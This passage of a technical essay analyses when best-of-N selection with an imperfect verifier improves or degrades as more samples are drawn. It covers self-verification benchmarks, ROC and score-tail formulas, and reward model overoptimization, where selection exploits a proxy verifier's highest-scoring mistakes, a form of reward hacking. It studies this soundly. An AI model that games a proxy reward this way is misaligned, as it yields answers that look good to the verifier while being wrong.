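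The set of questions also changes along the curve, since questions that the generator rarely solves join it as N grows. These questions may lower the average, but they can also raise it, as Problem 11 shows. Its one correct candidate has the highest score of all its candidates, so the verifier gets the question right whenever that candidate is in the pool. The question counts only in those pools, which are about 5% of random pools of 10 and half of random pools of 100. As N grows, a question like this adds more successes to the average even though the verifier's selection hasn't changed. Following a fixed set of questions would separate the effect of the changing set from any change in selection.

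A third complication comes from a filter. To reduce noise, the team removed every question that majority voting over 200 candidates answers correctly. They also removed questions on which 50 random candidates would very probably be all correct or all wrong. This second rule may have removed Problem 11 itself, since a random 50 candidates miss its correct answer three times out of four. The paper's coverage figures limit how many questions can remain after the first rule:

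| | Questions with a correct candidate | Solved by majority voting | Left for the curve, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| MATH | 495 | 460 | 35 |
| LiveBench Math | 164 | 118 | 46 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 137 | 75 | 62 |

The filter is a reasonable way to find questions where a verifier could improve on voting, but it removes the questions that voting got right, where a verifier can do harm. On MATH, majority voting solved 460 questions and self-verification without the tie-break solved 457, so the verifier's losses among the removed questions exceed its gains among the others by three. If it solved 20 of the 35 questions that voting missed, for example, it must have missed 23 of the 460 that voting got right, and the curve for MATH can't show those losses.

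The removed questions are also where a decline might appear. In the 2023 comparison, the outcome-trained verifier got worse with more samples on the easiest fifth of the problems, and majority voting presumably solves nearly all of those. If Gemini 1.5 Pro had the same weakness, the plot would not show it because of this filter.

A recent experiment with AI-written workflows shows how much such a filter can matter. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) looked at 181 cases in which the majority choice was wrong but a correct workflow was among the top three. A verification step picked correctly in 90 of them, compared with an expected 66 for a random choice. But across all contested cases, the same step also overturned 175 correct majority decisions, and accuracy fell in eight of the nine sets of candidates.

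These curves are based on less data than their smoothness suggests, as are other curves drawn from one pool. They average 20 random draws from a single run, and at N = 200 with all 50 checks in use, the draws are identical. At that setting, a single AIME question moves the curve by at least 14 points.

Implicit scaling may still be true, since the rise appeared on all four benchmarks and the explanation is plausible. But the evidence comes from one run of one model on at most 150 questions, all of them ones where voting had failed. Zhao and colleagues also didn't measure whether the solutions selected from larger pools were better written. One could test this fairly easily by having people or another model grade the selected solutions for rigour at each N.

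### Comparing and rewriting

The paper uses "implicit scaling" in a second sense as well. A larger pool gives the verifier other solutions to compare a candidate with, and a disagreement between two solutions suggests where to look for a mistake. In this sense the check itself does get better information. The procedure compares candidates only in the tie-break, and the paper measures the effect of the tie-break only at 200 candidates:

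| | Majority voting | Self-verification, no tie-break | Self-verification with tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| MATH | 460 | 457 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math | 118 | 125 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 75 | 94 | 97 |

On MATH, the whole advantage over majority voting comes from the tie-break. The three best candidates there have an average score of nearly 90%, so the scores alone hardly distinguish them. On LiveBench Reasoning the separate checks already provide 19 of the 22 extra questions. (The paper gives AIME as 14 questions in this comparison and 15 elsewhere.)

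The evidence for rewriting solutions as proofs is thinner. Zhao and colleagues tested four versions of the checking prompt on 1,080 candidates for 54 hard MATH problems and 120 candidates for 6 AIME problems. A candidate failed if enough of its 20 checks found an error, and they set the threshold to balance the two kinds of mistake. They call it a false positive when the verifier rejects a correct solution and a false negative when it accepts a wrong one. That is the reverse of usual usage, though it makes sense if "positive" means that the verifier has found an error. In plain terms, the results were:

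| Prompt | MATH: correct rejected | MATH: wrong accepted | AIME: correct rejected | AIME: wrong accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 14% | 17% | 7% | 7% |
| Shortened | 17% | 17% | 7% | 7% |
| No rewriting | 16% | 18% | 11% | 12% |
| Parts checked in separate conversations | 19% | 23% | 11% | 14% |

Without the rewriting, the error rates on MATH rise by only 1 or 2 points. The difference on AIME is larger, but it comes from six problems. Splitting the check into separate conversations does more harm on MATH. Swapping the labels back would hardly change these conclusions, because the two error rates are very close in most rows.

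The checking prompts ask the model to repair any error it finds and see whether the answer changes, so a check is partly a new attempt at the problem. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a paper on questions about videos, warns that a verifier can beat majority voting because it solves the question better than the generator does, without being good at judging candidates. It proposes controls that separate the two, such as scoring strictly on the candidates. Zhao and colleagues ran no such control. New attempts are unlikely to explain the result on Problem 11, where the model had found the answer 601 only once in 200 tries, yet 49 of 50 checks accepted it. They may explain part of the gain on the LiveBench puzzles, which the model solves 45% of the time on one try.

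### How well do models check without guidance?

The long prompts seemed necessary because models at the time were poor at checking solutions when simply asked to. To measure this, Zhao and colleagues built a benchmark from questions left over from their search experiments, each with one correct and one wrong solution. In the first task, a model sees a single solution and judges it. In the second, it sees both and must pick the correct one, with only a short suggestion to look for where they disagree.

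| | Accepts a correct solution | Rejects a wrong solution | Picks the correct one of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.5% | 31.0% | 43.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6% | 22.5% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.5% | 44.5% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 75.4% | 56.5% | 80% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 68.8% | 84.5% |
| Random guessing | 80% | 20% | 50% |

The models mostly failed by accepting wrong solutions. In one example, a wrong solution to a Web-of-Lies puzzle relies on a statement that isn't in the puzzle. Asking a model five times and taking the majority verdict often didn't help, and it lowered GPT-4o's score on the second task from 43.2% to 35.4%. When a model tends to give the wrong verdict, a majority vote makes that verdict more likely.

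These scores probably understate how well the models checked ordinary solutions. The team picked the entries by hand from solutions left over from Gemini 1.5 Pro's search, so hard-to-judge cases are overrepresented. The models are also long out of date. The two trained to reason at length, o1-preview and Flash Thinking, were already much better than the others at choosing between two solutions.

Later measurements use different tasks, so they can't give an exact rate of improvement. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash choose between two attempts by AI agents at tasks in a computer terminal. Gemini chose correctly 73.1% of the time with the coarsest scoring scale and 77.5% with a finer one. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) found that strong and weak verifiers differ mainly in how well they detect errors, which fits the wide spread in the table's middle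 column.

Guidance still matters for newer models. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested four smaller open models and two frontier models on competition proofs that people had graded, and found that every model's accuracy depended on the prompt. The open models were at most about 10% less accurate than the frontier ones, but up to about 25% less consistent from one check to the next. A set of specialised prompts raised the smaller models' accuracy by up to 9.1%, enough for Qwen3.5-35B to match Gemini 3.1 Pro. They conclude that the smaller models already had the mathematical ability to check these proofs, but that general prompts often failed to bring it out. Zhao and colleagues had drawn much the same conclusion about Gemini 1.5 Pro.

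Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found that models gained the least accuracy from verifying their own answers and the most from using a verifier from a different model family. They compared 37 models on nine benchmarks, measuring how much accuracy a generator gains if it keeps sampling until the verifier accepts a candidate. With unlimited samples, that gain is the share of accepted candidates that are correct minus the generator's accuracy on one try. Models that were better at solving problems were more accurate verifiers overall, but they were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

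Lu and colleagues suggest that newer models gain little from a separate check because they already check themselves while solving. They searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of outputs from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If they are right, the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro may be unusually favourable. It was not a reasoning model, so a careful separate check could still find many mistakes that a current model would have caught in its first answer.

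*Verification Mirage* (2026) isolated the problem more directly, using questions about medical images. Six models each judged the same set of wrong answers, collected from all six, with the authorship hidden. The analysis controlled for how readily each verifier accepts answers and how convincing each error is. For every model, the odds of accepting an error were still 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the error was its own. This is a bad sign for best-of-N with self-verification, because a larger pool of samples contains more of the errors that the verifier tends to miss.

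Even so, a recent setup has gained from more samples. *FineVerify* (2026) had GPT-5-mini answer research questions that require searching through documents. The model split each question into smaller ones and checked each candidate answer against them using the evidence it had found. Accuracy on one benchmark rose from 49.5% with one candidate to 67.5% with 12 and 70.0% with 16. A competing method, which gave the model all the candidates and asked it to combine them, stopped improving between 12 and 16. These figures are best-of-N accuracy, which includes the gain in coverage, so they don't establish implicit scaling. Sixteen candidates is also a small pool compared with the one in the 2025 experiment.

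Stronger models still fail to select some of the correct answers they generate. Buvanesh and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro choose among eight of its own attempts at each terminal task by comparing summaries in random groups of four. Accuracy levelled off about 9 points below coverage, however much computation they used for checking. In a preliminary test with a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, they had other models judge its candidates instead, which could reduce the systematic part of the ranking errors.

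## When does a verifier that makes mistakes gain from every extra sample?

The 2023 PRM and Gemini's self-checks both let wrong solutions through, and both kept gaining from more samples. In probability theory, the exact condition for this on a single problem is that a higher-scored candidate is never less likely to be correct than a lower-scored one. A verifier can meet this condition without being accurate.

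Here, p is the solve rate, the chance that one candidate is correct, and N is the number of candidates. The formulas assume that the candidates are independent and that the verifier scores each one separately.

### Verifiers that only accept or reject

The simplest verifier gives each candidate a yes or a no, and the system submits one of the accepted candidates at random. If there are none, it fails. Let τ be the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong ones. A candidate is then both correct and accepted with probability a = τp, and accepted at all with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that the chance of submitting a correct answer is

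$$\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

The part in brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one candidate. The fraction a/s is the verifier's precision, the share of accepted candidates that are correct. Only the part in brackets depends on N, and it grows towards 1. Extra samples therefore never lower accuracy, which levels off at a/s.

Suppose the generator solves a problem 10% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct candidates and 5% of wrong ones. Then a is 0.09, s is 0.09 + 0.045 = 0.135, and the ceiling is 67%. With one candidate, accuracy is 9%, slightly below the 10% without a verifier, because the verifier sometimes rejects a correct answer and leaves nothing to submit. The table compares this lenient verifier with a strict one that accepts 50% of correct candidates and 1% of wrong ones.

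| N | 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: best-of-N accuracy | 9% | 51% | 63% | 67% | 67% |
| Lenient: conditional selection accuracy | 90% | 78% | 72% | 67% | 67% |
| Strict: best-of-N accuracy | 5% | 39% | 60% | 81% | 85% |
| Strict: conditional selection accuracy | 50% | 59% | 68% | 81% | 85% |

The strict verifier is worse with few candidates and better with 24 or more. Rejecting half of the correct candidates hurts a lot in a small pool but barely matters in a large one, where other correct candidates will pass. Iyengar found the same pattern when choosing verifier thresholds for an AI agent's software fixes. Using no verifier was best for one attempt, a lenient threshold was best for two, and a stricter one was best for four or more.

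The two verifiers also differ in conditional selection accuracy, which falls as N grows for the lenient one and rises for the strict one. By the formula, this accuracy rises if the verifier accepts fewer candidates than are correct (s < p) and falls if it accepts more. Here 10% of candidates are correct, and the lenient verifier accepts 13.5% while the strict one accepts 5.9%.

A common summary of a yes/no verifier is Youden's index, τ − f. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) uses it to analyse how far an imperfect verifier falls short of a perfect one. The paper's result implies that a system that samples until the verifier accepts something gains p(1 − p)(τ − f)/s over a single try, where s is the fraction of candidates the verifier accepts. The lenient verifier has a much higher index than the strict one, 0.85 against 0.49, but the strict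 one has the higher ceiling because it accepts less than half as many candidates. So you can't tell from the index alone which verifier will gain more from a large pool.

Iyengar also bounds how much false positives can reduce selection accuracy in a small pool. Compared with an otherwise identical verifier that rejects every wrong candidate, the reduction is at most N times the false acceptance rate. If a verifier accepts one in 10,000 wrong candidates, its false positives lower accuracy by at most 1 percentage point at N = 100. A curve that rises over the first hundred samples may therefore reflect a low false acceptance rate, and the ceiling may only become visible at much larger N.

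### Taking the highest score

Best-of-N works like a score threshold that rises as the pool grows. With 1,000 candidates, the winner usually comes from about the top 0.1% of scores. Larger pools therefore make selection accuracy depend less on the verifier's average precision over all the candidates it scores highly, and more on its local precision, the share of correct candidates among those with about the same score as the winner.

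Iyengar makes this exact. Sort the scores into bins, numbered from lowest to highest. Let r(b) be the chance that a candidate lands in bin b, c(b) the chance that it lands there and is correct, and R(b) the chance that it lands in bin b or lower. If the system breaks ties at random, best-of-N accuracy is

$$\sum_b \left(R(b)^N - R(b-1)^N\right)\frac{c(b)}{r(b)}$$

The difference in brackets is the chance that b is the highest occupied bin, meaning that all N candidates are in b or lower and at least one is in b. The fraction is the local precision of that bin. Best-of-N accuracy is therefore the average local precision at the pool's top score.

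There is an equivalent formula for continuous scores without ties:

$$N\,p\,\mathbb{E}\left[H(Y)^{N-1}\right]$$

Here Y is the score of a random correct candidate, H(Y) is the chance that another candidate scores lower, and 𝔼 is the average over Y. Np is the expected number of correct candidates, and the average is the chance that a given correct candidate scores higher than all N − 1 others.

An extra candidate can only raise the pool's top score or leave it unchanged, so more candidates can't lower accuracy if local precision never falls as the score rises. This holds even if the verifier accepts many wrong candidates and rejects many correct ones.

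The formula also gives the limit of selection accuracy as N grows. The top score approaches the upper end of the verifier's range, so accuracy approaches the local precision there. With binned scores, this is the fraction of candidates in the highest reachable bin that are correct. With continuous scores, the limit exists only if local precision converges to a single value as scores approach the upper end.

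A small change to the made-up problem used earlier for implicit scaling shows how much this top region matters. In that problem, 3% of candidates were correct and clean, with the highest score of 0.95, and accuracy reached 95% at N = 100. Now let one candidate in a thousand be wrong but score 0.99, in place of an obviously wrong one:

| N | 1 | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
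| Best-of-N accuracy | 30% | 42% | 33% | 86% | 37% | under 1% |

The rare false positives have almost no effect on selection from ten candidates, but they determine which candidate is selected in nearly every pool of 10,000. Someone who measured only up to 100 candidates would see the verifier's selection accuracy rise with more samples.

### The corner of the ROC curve that matters

The ROC curve is a standard way to describe a scoring verifier. For every threshold, it plots the share of correct candidates that pass against the share of wrong ones that pass. The strictest thresholds are near the origin because almost nothing passes. A verifier that guesses follows the diagonal, called the chance line.

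Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that on a single problem, the solve rate and the ROC curve determine best-of-N accuracy completely. If k is the slope of the curve at the origin, the long-run limit is

$$\frac{kp}{kp+(1-p)}$$

The slope is how many times more likely a correct candidate is than a wrong one to get a score at the very top. The limit is the same as before because the slope and the solve rate together determine the local precision at the top. For the lenient yes/no verifier, the corresponding ratio is 0.90/0.05 = 18, and putting k = 18 and p = 10% into the formula gives the same 67% ceiling as before.

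The same slope gives very different ceilings on easy and hard problems:

| Solve rate | Slope 18 | Slope 100 | Slope 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 67% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 15% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |

The bottom row applies to problems like tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which GPT-4 solved on about 0.1% of its tries. To have even a 50% chance on such a problem in the long run, a verifier must be about 1,000 times as likely to give a top score to a correct candidate as to a wrong one. If some correct candidates score above every possible wrong one, as in the made-up problem before the change, the curve rises vertically from the origin and the limit is 100%.

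Dorner and colleagues also prove that accuracy never falls with N if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right. This is equivalent to the earlier condition, because the slope at each threshold increases with local precision.

Medical statisticians have long worked with the same condition. In *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters*, a paper on simulating how radiologists read images, Hillis, Smith and Chen (2022) call a score "proper" if it always rises with the likelihood of disease, which makes its curve concave. An improper curve can have a hook, where it dips below the chance line in one corner. They report that hooks don't appear in curves fitted to reliable radiology data, and take this as strong evidence that the true curves have none. Assuming the same of a learned verifier would be risky, because a hook at the lower left involves only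 its highest-scoring mistakes, which may be too rare to show up in its training data.

Such a hook can be hard to notice. Hillis and colleagues plot one type of curve in which one group's scores vary four times as much as the other's. If the wrong candidates are the more variable group, a verifier can rank a correct candidate above a wrong one 95% of the time and still have a hook. By their formula, the crossing occurs where about 1.2% of wrong candidates pass the threshold. At stricter thresholds, a wrong candidate is more likely to pass than a correct one, so this verifier would fail in very large pools.

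### A contest between upper tails

Yano and colleagues describe the same process as a contest between correct and wrong candidates. A pool of N candidates contains about Np correct ones and N(1 − p) wrong ones, and best-of-N succeeds if the highest score among the correct ones exceeds the highest score among the wrong ones. When N is large, both scores come from the upper tails of their distributions.

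The first extra sample depends on something else. With two candidates, the verifier's choice matters only if one is correct and the other wrong, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). Let A be the chance that the verifier ranks such a pair correctly, which is also the area under the ROC curve. Dorner and colleagues give the gain from one candidate to two, which simplifies to

$$p(1-p)(2A-1)$$

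Accuracy rises at this step if the verifier ranks more than half of such pairs correctly. This tests the average pair, whereas the long run depends on the best few candidates of each kind. Yano and colleagues combine the two into four patterns. The table adds what each requires when both sets of scores follow normal distributions, using "spread" for the standard deviation:

| First step | Long run | With normal scores |
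|---|---|---|
| Up | Towards 100% | Correct scores have the higher mean and at least as wide a spread |
| Down | Towards 100% | Correct scores have the lower mean but the wider spread |
| Up | Towards 0% | Correct scores have the higher mean but the narrower spread |
| Down | Towards 0% | Correct scores have the lower mean and no wider a spread |

With enough samples, the spreads of the scores matter more than their means, because the highest of many normally distributed scores rises in proportion to their spread. If wrong candidates' scores have the wider spread, the best wrong score eventually overtakes the best correct one, however far ahead the correct candidates are on average. Yano and colleagues found that wrong candidates' scores had the wider spread for most of the reward models they tested.

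As the number of samples grows, selection accuracy can also approach a limit between 0% and 100%. Yano and colleagues describe this critical case but expect it to be very rare, because with normally distributed scores it occurs only if correct and wrong candidates have identical score distributions. It seems much less rare for verifiers whose scores have a maximum. If some correct and some wrong candidates get the maximum score, accuracy approaches the share of correct candidates among them.

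Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, had already listed the same four patterns. They also state a theorem that the curve turns at most once, whatever the true quality of the answers. The theorem is too strong, because accuracy in the changed made-up problem turns three times: it rises to 42%, falls to 33%, climbs to 86% and then falls towards zero. But accuracy can't turn more often than local precision does as the score rises. With normal scores, local precision turns at most once, so the four patterns cover every case. With other distributions, knowing how accuracy changes at the first step and in the long run doesn't determine the shape of the curve in between.

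When scores are normally distributed, the exact formula shows that three similar verifiers can become very different. In the table below, the solve rate is 10%, scores for correct answers have mean 1 and spread 1, and scores for wrong answers have mean 0. The verifiers differ only in the spread of their scores for wrong answers.

| Spread of wrong scores | Pairs ranked correctly | N = 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
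|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 10% | 29% | 52% | 71% | 83% |
| 1.25 | 73% | 10% | 22% | 24% | 20% | 14% |
| 1.5 | 71% | 10% | 17% | 9% | 2% | under 1% |

These verifiers would score within 5 points of one another on an ordinary test of how well they rank pairs, but when choosing among 10,000 candidates, one is right 83% of the time and another almost never. Dorner and colleagues prove that results from small numbers of samples also can't determine how a verifier will perform as the number grows.

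Even the best of the three improves slowly. A perfect verifier fails only if every candidate is wrong, which has probability (1 − p)^N. At a solve rate of p = 10%, it would reach 65% accuracy at N = 10 and over 99.99% at N = 100, and about seven more samples would halve its error no matter how many the system had already drawn. An imperfect verifier also needs a correct candidate to score higher than the best wrong one, and the best wrong score rises with N too. Yano and colleagues show that if the spread of the correct scores is q times that of the wrong ones, with q above 1, the error falls roughly as N to the power −(q² − 1), apart from slower-changing factors. At q = 1.25, each halving of the error takes about 3.4 times as many samples. With equal spreads, the improvement is even slower.

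### Estimating when accuracy turns

For the pattern that rises and then falls, Yano and colleagues derive a simple estimate of where the advantage changes sides. The chance that a normal score lies more than z standard deviations above its mean shrinks roughly like exp(−z²/2). Among N scores, the highest is therefore typically about where this chance equals 1/N, which gives z = √(2 ln N). The best correct and best wrong scores are then roughly

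$$\mu_c+\sigma_c\sqrt{2\ln N}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mu_w+\sigma_w\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

where μ is a mean, σ is a standard deviation, and the subscripts stand for correct and wrong. Setting the two equal and solving for N gives

$$N^*=\exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

If the means are one unit apart and the spreads differ by 0.5, the exponent is 1/(2 × 0.25) = 2 and N* is about 7. If the spreads differ by 0.25, the exponent is 8 and N* is about 3,000. If they differ by 0.1, the exponent is 50 and N* is about 5 × 10²¹, more samples than anyone will ever draw. A verifier's selection accuracy may therefore seem never to decline when the spreads are almost equal.

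The ratio (μ_c − μ_w)/(σ_w − σ_c) gives the threshold, in standard deviations above either mean, at which correct and wrong candidates are equally likely to pass. The ROC curve crosses the chance line at this threshold, so N* estimates how many samples it takes to reach the hook, where the curve falls below that line.

Yano and colleagues say that N* marks this crossover and is not the exact number of candidates that gives the highest accuracy, though the two values agreed well in their simulations. The two values also agree in the last row of the table above, where accuracy peaks at about 17% near N = 7, but differ in the middle row. There N* is about 3,000, while accuracy peaks at about 24% near N = 50 and has dropped to 17% by N = 3,000.

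One reason is that accuracy peaks where local precision peaks, which happens before correct candidates lose all their advantage. Another is that √(2 ln N) overestimates the best score. In the middle row, the curves cross at four standard deviations, and only about one normal score in 32,000 is higher than that. At N = 30,000, accuracy is still about 11%, just above the solve rate.

N* also leaves out the solve rate. At p = 10%, wrong candidates outnumber correct ones nine to one, so they have many more chances at a high score. Yano and colleagues give a version that replaces N with Np for the correct candidates and N(1 − p) for the wrong ones. In the middle row, this version has no solution, because the typical best wrong score is higher than the typical best correct score at every pool size. Accuracy still more than doubles before it falls, so extra samples can help even without a crossover.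 When Yano and colleagues used N* to decide when to stop sampling, including the solve rate changed accuracy very little.

Real scores also may not be normally distributed. Many verifiers output a probability or a share of passed checks, which can't exceed 1, and a few wrong candidates at that maximum can determine the limit regardless of the spreads. The formulas also assume that candidates are independent and that each is scored alone, so they don't cover near-duplicate candidates or pairwise comparison. Repeated checks fit the formulas but change the score distributions.

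A benchmark curve averages over problems with different solve rates and score distributions. Iyengar shows that an average solve rate can greatly overstate coverage, the share of problems solved at least once. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would give 96% coverage. The measured solve rates give only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. The verifier's error rates also vary between problems. If many problems have false acceptance rates near zero, accuracy on each levels off at a different number of samples, and the average can keep rising slowly for a long time. The average can also hide falling accuracy on some problems when accuracy rises on others.

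### Implicit scaling as an upper-tail effect

Zhao and colleagues attributed implicit scaling to solution quality, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution without flaws. The formulas suggest a more precise interpretation, which the experiment did not test. Gemini's best correct solutions may have scored higher than its best wrong ones, making local precision highest near the top. Larger pools would then have produced higher top scores and therefore more correct submissions.

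The strict yes/no verifier behaves in much the same way. It rejects half of the correct candidates, as Gemini might reject correct solutions that skip a step. Its conditional selection accuracy still rises with more samples because a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct candidate that passes.

Uneven quality among correct solutions is useful because it spreads out their scores, giving them a longer upper tail. But wrong solutions also vary in quality, so a larger pool raises the best wrong score too.

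On Problem 11, the one correct candidate scored 98%, and the best score among the 199 wrong ones was 76%. This is little evidence about rarer mistakes, since a wrong candidate that appears once in a thousand tries would probably be missing from this pool. With 50 checks per candidate, accuracy on any problem tends, as the number of samples grows, to the share of correct solutions among those that pass all 50 checks. That share is 100% if some correct solutions can pass them all and no wrong ones can.

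## Do verifier size and training data explain the difference?

Size can't be the whole explanation. Lightman and colleagues built both main verifiers from GPT-4, yet the step-level verifier's lead over the outcome-trained one widened as the number of samples grew to 1,860. Special training can't be essential either, because Gemini 1.5 Pro checked its own answers without it. Still, a larger or better-trained verifier might handle more samples before its mistakes start to lower selection accuracy, and experiments with reward models suggest that it does.

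### Larger reward models peak later

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how best-of-N changes with the size of the reward model. The reward models scored answers to everyday instructions by how much a person would like them. Human labels would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from 90% of the labels. A proxy then picked the answer it scored highest out of N, and the gold model scored that answer.

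Gold scores first rose with N and then fell. A simple formula fits the curves:

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}}$$

Here R is the gain in gold score over a single answer, and d measures how far selection shifts the answers from what the generator usually produces. The coefficient α sets the early gain and β the later loss, so R peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the formula using pools of up to 1,000 answers, and it still fit when they tested it on pools of up to 60,000.

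With the generator and the training data held fixed, larger proxies had a smaller β, so their curves peaked later. Since d grows very slowly with N, a small drop in β can move the peak to a much larger N. Suppose a curve peaks at d = 2, which is about 150 samples. If α stays the same and β falls by a quarter, the peak moves to about 3,300 samples. If β halves, it moves to about 24 million. The gain at the peak rises by only a third in the first case and doubles in the second. A test that stops at 1,860 samples could therefore miss the peak in a slightly better verifier's curve.

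This is old work on small models, but it isolates the effect of size well and covers the whole curve. Its main weakness is that it measures preference scores rather than correct answers. The gold and proxy models also shared an architecture, so they may have shared mistakes that a human judge would have caught.

With a 12-million-parameter proxy, training on more comparisons also raised gold scores and weakened their decline, although α and β changed less regularly than they did with size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four times as much new data improved the gold score substantially, but going over the same data four times didn't improve it. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons do equally well at N = 1,000, whatever their mix of size and data. If so, size and data are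 largely interchangeable ways to get a more accurate verifier.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a larger version of the data experiment in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Each proxy then chose from up to 8,192 answers. The gain at the peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so returns diminished steeply. Under that law, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would come by about 10,000. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fits about equally well, so the exact law is uncertain. The trend held when random noise changed a third of the labels.

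Their theory also links the amount of data to the useful number of samples. If true quality follows a normal distribution with spread σ, the gain from any selection method is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where K is the square of d in the earlier formula, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K passes the second term, the data set the limit and the bound stops rising. K is roughly ln N − 1, so the number of samples worth drawing grows at most in proportion to M. The selection method that Aouad and colleagues construct to show what is achievable only guarantees growth with the square root of M. They tested the height of the peak against this theory, though, and not its position.

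### Size on problems with right answers

Newer size comparisons on problems with right answers fit this picture, but few follow the whole curve. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, a 2026 conference paper, Chen, Wang and colleagues trained PRMs from seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy on mathematics rose quickly among the smaller sizes and more slowly among the larger ones. All the verifiers came from one model family and judged answers from the same generator, so the comparison isolates size fairly well. But it plots accuracy against verifier size, not N, so it can't show whether accuracy keeps rising up to a larger N with larger verifiers.

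Verifier size may make little difference until there are many samples to choose from. Dorner and colleagues used Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters, neither with any special training, to rate answers from a 1.7-billion-parameter generator. Each verifier scored an answer by averaging five ratings from 0 to 10. On GSM8K, the two were equally accurate with few samples, but the larger one was noticeably better when there were more. A test with few samples would therefore have missed the benefit of size. This fits their proof that results from small numbers of samples can't predict those from large numbers.

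In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) also measured accuracy over a range of N for reward models with 9 billion and 32 billion parameters, trained on the same data. The larger models did better overall. In most tests, accuracy rose with N at both sizes, so 9 billion parameters were enough to avoid an obvious decline in those tests.

A comparison on geometry problems suggests that training data can matter more than size. Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, tested verifiers on 184 hard problems with 16 candidates each. They selected answers by a weighted vote, in which higher-scored candidates count for more:

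| Verifier | Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (majority voting) | – | 42.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Candidates from easy and medium problems | 46.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Candidates from easy, medium and hard problems | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Candidates from easy, medium and hard problems | 57.6% |

With the same training data, the 32-billion-parameter verifier beats the 7-billion-parameter one by about 4 points, or 8 problems. The larger verifier also belongs to a newer model family, so the gap can't be attributed to size alone. The gap is an average over two training runs, and none of the tested differences between individual runs was statistically significant.

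Yue and Qu estimate that in-domain data (labelled candidates from the same kind of problem) adds 10 to 11 points at either size. For the 32-billion-parameter model, that is the difference between a trained and an untrained verifier. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the figure in their results that matches this estimate is the gain over majority voting, which uses no verifier. In a narrower comparison, adding hard problems to the 7-billion-parameter verifier's training data raised accuracy by about 7 points. Training on hard problems alone gave similar accuracy on these 184 problems, so the kind of data seems to have mattered more than the amount.

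These results all measure accuracy at a single N, using weighted voting. Weighted voting can hide the few high-scoring mistakes that would determine which answer best-of-N selects from a large pool.

### Labelling the mistakes that best-of-N would pick

If a verifier is simply noisy, more samples need not hurt. Gao and colleagues show that when a verifier's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, answers with higher scores are always better on average. If quality and noise have equal variance, half of any increase in score reflects better quality, on average. A decline in the quality of the selected answers therefore requires another kind of error. They think the main cause is that the top-scoring answers in large pools differ from those in the verifier's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the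 verifier would learn to prefer length, and selecting from a large pool would then produce answers that are far too long.

This suggests training a verifier on the kind of answer that gets selected from large pools, which is close to what Lightman and colleagues did for the step-level verifier. They generated many solutions to each problem and scored them with their best PRM so far. Instead of random solutions, they gave labellers "convincing" wrong ones, which had a high score but a wrong final answer, to mark step by step. At several points they retrained the PRM on the new labels and used the improved PRM to choose the next solutions. In some rounds they took the most convincing wrong solutions to each problem, and in others the most convincing ones across all problems.

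Every such solution is useful for training because the PRM must have misjudged at least one step, unless the automatic check misgraded the final answer. More importantly for best-of-N, these are the false positives it would select, so training the PRM to score them lower shrinks the upper tail of the scores for wrong solutions.

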